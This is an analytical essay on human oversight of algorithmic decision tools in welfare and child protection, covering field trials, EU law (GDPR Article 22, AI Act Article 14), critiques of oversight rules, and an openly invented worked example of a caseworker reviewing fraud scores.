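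Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together*, ran a randomised trial in another, larger Colorado county. Teams could see the score for some of the 4,681 children but not for the others. The teams investigated about 30% of reports either way but chose different children. When the score was available, investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% otherwise. Over the following months, hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among all children whose score the team could see.

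The teams did not achieve this by investigating more of the children with high scores, so Grimon and Mills searched their notes for signs that the teams' attention had shifted. When teams had the score, their notes were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and 4.3 points more likely to use words such as "new", "prior" or "immediate", which suggest that the team was comparing the current report with the family's past. The benefits were largest in complicated cases, perhaps because the score summed up a long, untidy history and left the team more time for what the caller had just told them.

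This is the best field evidence so far that a score can make workers more attentive to affected people, and it rests partly on hospital records that the teams could not influence. The notes are weaker evidence because the researchers chose the words to look for, both differences are small, and the first could well be due to chance. A team can also write "two siblings" without caring about either of them. The trial can't show whether scores cause moral deskilling, because the same workers handled families with and without scores.

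The score also seemed to protect some families from unwarranted visits. Without it, teams were far more likely to investigate low-risk Black children than other low-risk children, and with it they investigated both groups at similar rates. Only 170 of the children were Black, so the size of this effect is very uncertain.

The two counties may have had different results partly because of when teams saw the score. In Douglas County, teams first formed a view and then defended it. In the trial, they heard the whole report, saw the score, and then discussed what to do. Both groups heard about the child before they saw the score. The counties differed in other ways, and Eiermann and colleagues examined far fewer cases, so this explanation needs separate testing.

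### When officials keep the person in view

A child protection worker starts with a caller's account of a particular child. A Robodebt letter started with two figures that did not match, and the case included an account of the recipient's circumstances only if the recipient managed to supply one. This difference probably matters more than how sophisticated the software is. Robodebt harmed people using simple division, while Colorado's child protection teams used a statistical model with hundreds of variables and apparently looked more closely at families.

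Explaining one's circumstances helps only if the official is allowed to act on the explanation. Allegheny's workers could ask a supervisor to overrule a mandatory investigation, and supervisors often agreed. A Dutch official who learned why a mother had no receipt still had to apply the all-or-nothing rule. What happens when officials do nothing also matters. If a Colorado team takes no action, the family usually hears nothing, whereas under Robodebt a claimant who did not reply got a debt if no official checked.

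However, these cases are not a fair sample. Governments set up inquiries into disasters, while researchers get access to agencies that agree to be observed, and these agencies have often introduced their tools with care. Child protection workers are also trained to think about children's needs and know that a child may die if they miss something, whereas benefits caseworkers rarely learn what they have missed.

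Even in child protection, officials mainly keep the child in view. The parents are absent when the team discusses them, and the team hears the story from someone else, who may be a worried teacher or an angry former husband. The claimant with a score of 82 is in the same position as the parents, since his file describes what he is suspected of. The caseworker would have to phone him to hear his side, and she would need the authority to let his payment continue once he had explained.

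## Human oversight that keeps affected people in view

European law gives some support to a caseworker who wants to overrule a fraud score, but it does not require her to phone the claimant or find out how a suspension would affect him.

### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects. The right has several exceptions, such as when a national law authorises these decisions and protects people's interests. A benefits office that let software suspend payments by itself would need such an exception.

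An office might try to avoid Article 22 by having a caseworker click "confirm". *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) quotes official guidance that human involvement must be meaningful and not "just a token gesture". In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, the claimant's score of 82 might count as an automated decision if caseworkers almost always follow it.

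The EU's AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, which include software that helps authorities grant or withdraw benefits. *Article 14*, published online by the European Commission, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although national law can waive this for the police and border control.

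These duties mostly concern how the overseer deals with the system. A caseworker could understand how the software calculates a score of 82 and still not know that the claimant has children. The Act also doesn't cover software that only executes rules written by people, so a scheme like Robodebt would probably fall outside it.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems,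 on quality management.

Systems on the market before these dates don't have to meet the new duties unless their design changes significantly. The original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make such systems comply. The 2026 regulation also weakened organisations' duty to ensure that staff understand AI, and now requires them only to support that understanding.

Article 22 may change too. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that a European Commission proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. A draft compromise among member states appeared to drop this change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that member states agreed on their position in October 2026 but still had to negotiate with the Parliament. The existing Article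 22 therefore still applies.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and manuals that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. Green argues that all 41 depend on people being able to provide this oversight, and that most people cannot.

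Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often override risk scores, but frequently to detain people whom the tool recommended releasing. Explaining a recommendation can lead people to trust it more even when it is wrong. Part of the difficulty is that governments adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes.

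Green found that judges, law students and laypeople who saw a risk score in simulated bail and sentencing decisions gave risk more weight relative to other considerations, apparently without realising it. This matters for moral perception because a defendant's job or children would then count for less, even if the judge had noticed them. These were simulations, but they come closer to measuring how people weigh considerations than most experiments on responsibility do.

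Green's second objection is that oversight rules make bad systems look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided that the score did not determine the sentence. The court upheld one man's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useless unless it changes some sentences, and that it then has to be good enough to do so.

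Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation and the department disciplined the detective, even though the chief himself had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective served as a moral crumple zone, taking the blame in place of the people who had bought the system and kept using it.

Much of Green's evidence, however, is about how well people predict. Suppose a caseworker overrides a fraud score of 82 because suspending payments would leave two children without food. She may be right to keep paying while she investigates, even if she is wrong about the fraud.

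### Four conditions for effective oversight

Green's evidence doesn't show whether oversight fails because people can't do it or because organisations make it impossible. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that overseers can reduce risks if they meet four conditions.

| Condition | What the caseworker needs | Step in the chain | Counterpart in Article 14 |
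|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The ability to stop a suspension | Acting | Override and stop functions |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the score and the case to recognise a mistake | Noticing | Understanding the system and its output |
| Self-control | Enough attention to decide, and freedom to follow through | Noticing and acting | Override functions and awareness of automation bias |
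| Fitting intentions | The wish to protect claimants from harm | Weighing | Almost none |

The table has no separate row for owning because Sterz and colleagues treat anyone who meets the first three conditions as morally responsible, whether or not she feels responsible. Someone who doesn't feel responsible may still fail to act, so an office also has to consider whether people feel responsible.

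Laws can't easily prescribe intentions, but employers can influence them. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that motivating, satisfying work makes suitable intentions more likely. Sterz and colleagues warn that giving one person conflicting roles can make them less likely. A caseworker who must both protect claimants from wrongful suspensions and meet a savings target has such a conflict.

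The four conditions help explain results that Green's general conclusion does not. Judges who override risk scores have causal power, but they may lack the knowledge or intention to treat defendants fairly. Green mentions Allegheny County's child protection workers, who caught many faulty scores, as an exception, but they seem less exceptional given how much they knew about each family.

Green's objections also expose weaknesses in the four conditions. If oversight fails, someone can always say afterwards that a condition was missing, and Sterz and colleagues argue conceptually, without testing whether offices can meet all four. The knowledge condition is especially hard to meet when the software makes the same prediction better than the overseer does. She then needs information that the software lacks, such as why the claimant's reports were late.

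Green's objection about legitimacy would stand even if the overseer were perfect. If an office uses a score for an unjust purpose, an overseer who corrects all the score's errors helps the office pursue that purpose more accurately and makes the injustice harder to oppose. The Dutch officials who had to reclaim whole childcare allowances lacked the causal power to change the outcome, and only a different rule could have given it to them.

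### An invented example

This example uses invented numbers to show how an office could find the weak step in its oversight. Suppose software flags 1,000 claimants, 100 of them wrongly. A caseworker corrects a wrong flag only if she notices what is at stake for the claimant, gives it weight, treats the decision as her own and acts. Each figure below is her chance of completing a step after completing the earlier ones, so the share of wrong flags she corrects is the product of all four.

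In the first design, she sees the score first and needs a supervisor's approval to overrule it. Her chance of rescuing a claimant is 0.30 × 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.072, or about 7 in 100.

| Design | Notices | Gives weight | Takes ownership | Acts | Rescued out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score first, supervisor approves overrides | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 7 |
| Phone call added | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 18 |
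| Phone call, and no approval needed | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 32 |

Noticing is the bottleneck in the first design. The caseworker would rescue 24 people if she noticed everything, but only 9 if she gave full weight to everything she noticed. Once she phones claimants, acting becomes the bottleneck, because she often learns why a suspension would be wrong but can't get it stopped. When she no longer needs approval, the bottleneck is ownership.

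She has to phone all 1,000 claimants because nobody knows which 100 the software wrongly flagged. At 15 minutes each, the calls take 250 hours, or about 23 hours for each additional person rescued if she needs approval and 10 hours if she doesn't. Requiring approval therefore wastes more than half of the calls' value.

The calls may also lead her to spare people the software flagged correctly. If this happens in 5% of the other 900 cases, 45 people keep payments they should not get, more than the 32 she rescues. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much worse it is to leave an innocent family without money than to pay someone wrongly for another month.

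The steps in the table can also affect one another. For example, a caseworker whose supervisor keeps rejecting her overrides may stop looking for reasons to make them.

### What could strengthen each step

Each remedy below helps mainly with one or two steps. All of them have drawbacks, and an office can formally comply with any of them without helping claimants.

| Remedy | Step it mainly helps | Cost | How it becomes a formality |
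|---|---|---|---|
| A real choice of options | Owning | Slower decisions, with more errors where the software is right | Supervisors reverse every unusual choice |
| Explicit instructions instead of vague goals | Owning, by the manager | Less room for unusual cases | The manager signs a rule that the vendor wrote |
| A first judgment before the score | Noticing | Time, and stubbornness about first impressions | Staff type "no concerns" to unlock the score |
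| Case details or contact | Noticing and weighing | Time, and an advantage for likeable claimants | Callers follow a script about missing documents |
| Written reasons | Owning | Time, and possibly fewer overrides | Staff paste in the same sentence |
| Caseload limits | Noticing | More staff or longer waits | Managers stop counting "simple" cases |
| Appeals | Noticing and acting | Slower recovery of money, and some wrongful payments | The reviewer sees the same score and confirms it |

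The remedy with the best experimental support is to have decision-makers form their own judgment before they see the score. Someone who sees a high score first tends to notice information that fits it. Green and Sterz et al. both cite an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), which made people think for themselves before they could rely on an AI's suggestion. This reduced overreliance, although people liked such designs less. The task was to make meals lower in carbohydrates, so the experiment did not test whether people notice another person's interests.

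Judging a case before seeing the score can also make people defensive. This may have happened in Douglas County, where teams explained away scores that contradicted their first judgment. An office could therefore ask the caseworker to list what matters in the file before she sees the score, but to decide only after she has seen it.

The evidence on contact with claimants is only indirect, from sources such as studies of Milgram's participants and Allegheny's workers. An office could easily test its effect directly by having caseworkers phone a random half of the people the software flags before deciding on a suspension. The office should check whether claimants who speak the language well benefit more from the calls than others, since a call also reveals traits, such as fluency, that may prejudice caseworkers.

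Requiring written reasons only for overrides may discourage them. Sterz and colleagues note that someone who has to explain her decision may pay closer attention, but may also avoid an override she would find hard to justify. Suppose written reasons in the first invented design raise ownership from 0.60 to 0.90 but lower the chance of acting from 0.50 to 0.30. The caseworker then rescues 6 people instead of 7, even though she feels more responsible. Allegheny County requires written reasons and a supervisor's approval to overrule its tool, and Green recommends that researchers evaluate such arrangements. An office could remove the imbalance by also requiring a short reason for confirming a suspension.

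Faas and colleagues found that real options seem to protect people's sense of responsibility, but their participants decided fastest and most accurately when they had only one option. An office therefore shouldn't add options just to make caseworkers feel responsible. Caseworkers need the option of letting a payment continue while they investigate, and supervisors have to respect that choice.

Explicit instructions would mainly affect the manager. In experiments by Köbis and colleagues, participants were far more honest when they had to write a machine's rules than when they could set a dial towards profit. A manager who has to write "suspend anyone who reports income late twice" may at least ask herself who reports late. But an explicit rule can still be inhumane, like the Dutch rule that required people to repay the whole allowance.

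Limiting caseloads could plausibly improve oversight, but no study has tested this directly. Sterz and colleagues note that people under severe time pressure may be unable to learn enough to correct a mistake, or even to press the override button in time. They also suggest using software to preselect which outputs a person should review. Caseworkers would then have more time for each remaining file, but a claimant whose case was wrongly classed as straightforward would not get even a brief review.

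Article 14 tries to counter automation bias by making overseers aware of it. This is probably too weak, because instructions do little to prevent the bias. Training may help more if it lets people practise on the system's mistakes. Sterz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who have encountered errors in training get better at spotting them. A benefits office could train staff on old cases in which a claimant later proved the score wrong, and include how the suspension had affected him.

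Appeals let the affected person supply what everyone else missed. Green objects that appeals help only after the harm is done, and only people who know about them and have the means to use them. He also doubts that a human reviewer will judge the algorithm better than the first official did. An office can partly meet these objections by continuing payments during an appeal and by giving the reviewer the claimant's account before the algorithm's score. It should also tell the manager how many appeals succeed and expect her to act on those that do, since the tribunal ruling against Robodebt's method did not help the scheme's other recipients.

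Inspectors would need more than a list of these features to know whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts simple checklists with costly empirical tests of whether people can oversee a system. In the benefits office, an inspector using a checklist would confirm that an override button exists. An inspector running an empirical test could slip 50 invented claimants with misleading scores into the queue and count how many of those cases the caseworkers decide correctly.

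### Checking the institution instead

An office may do more good by preventing wrong flags than by helping caseworkers correct them. In the invented example of 100 people whom the software flags wrongly, even the best of the three designs leaves 68 without payments. If an audit found that the software treats late pay from employers as a sign of fraud, and correcting this halved the wrong flags, only 46 innocent people would lose their payments under the weakest form of oversight. With the best design as well, the number would fall to 34.

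An audit can find this kind of error because it compares many cases. A caseworker may help one claimant whose employer pays late without realising that the same thing has happened to hundreds of others. The caseworker may also miss racial disparities, or the strain that many suspensions put on one housing estate.

Green proposes that agencies justify an algorithm in writing before they use it. They would first have to ask whether the use is acceptable at all, since he thinks some uses, such as police facial recognition, should be banned however accurate they become. They would then consider how much human discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If people are supposed to oversee the algorithm, the agency would have to show by experiment that they can, first with laypeople and then with its own staff. The public or an elected body would review the justification and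 could refuse approval. Since 2018, Cambridge, Massachusetts, has similarly required city departments to report to the council before they can use surveillance technology.

Under this scheme, a benefits office might let software check whether two income figures match, because that takes little discretion. Suspending a family's only income takes more discretion, because someone has to weigh the suspected fraud against what the family would lose. Green would leave that decision mainly to people, and would allow a score only if evidence showed that it improved their decisions.

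Institutional checks protect people better than individual review when errors are systematic, when the rule itself is unjust, or when officials have no power to depart from it. If the people in charge had heeded their own lawyers, such checks could have stopped Robodebt before any letters went out, which compliance officers could not have done however careful they were.

These checks can also become formalities. An agency that wants a system is likely to write a favourable report on it, and an auditor who measures only accuracy won't learn which claimants missed their rent after losing payments. Public approval doesn't guarantee protection either, since the Dutch parliament shared the blame for the childcare benefits scandal, and claimants suspected of fraud rarely have much support among voters. A review would protect them better if reviewers had to hear from people whose payments the agency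 had stopped.

Liability could put pressure on the managers whom individual oversight tends to shield. If the office had to pay the late fees and rent arrears caused by each wrongful suspension, the manager who set the threshold of 75 would see the cost in her budget. She might then raise the threshold or give caseworkers time to phone. But liability works only when claimants learn that the office has wronged them and can prove it. Even then, compensation paid two years later doesn't prevent an eviction.

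Individual review is better suited than audits to harms like these. An audit may show that 10% of flags are wrong, but it can't reveal on Thursday that a particular claimant's child is in hospital and his rent is due the next day. Without the review, he could only appeal after his payments had been suspended. Where an office can't review every case properly, it could let payments continue by default and suspend them only after someone has spoken to the claimant. This would delay the recovery of some money, but an innocent family would no longer lose its income because a caseworker failed to notice something.
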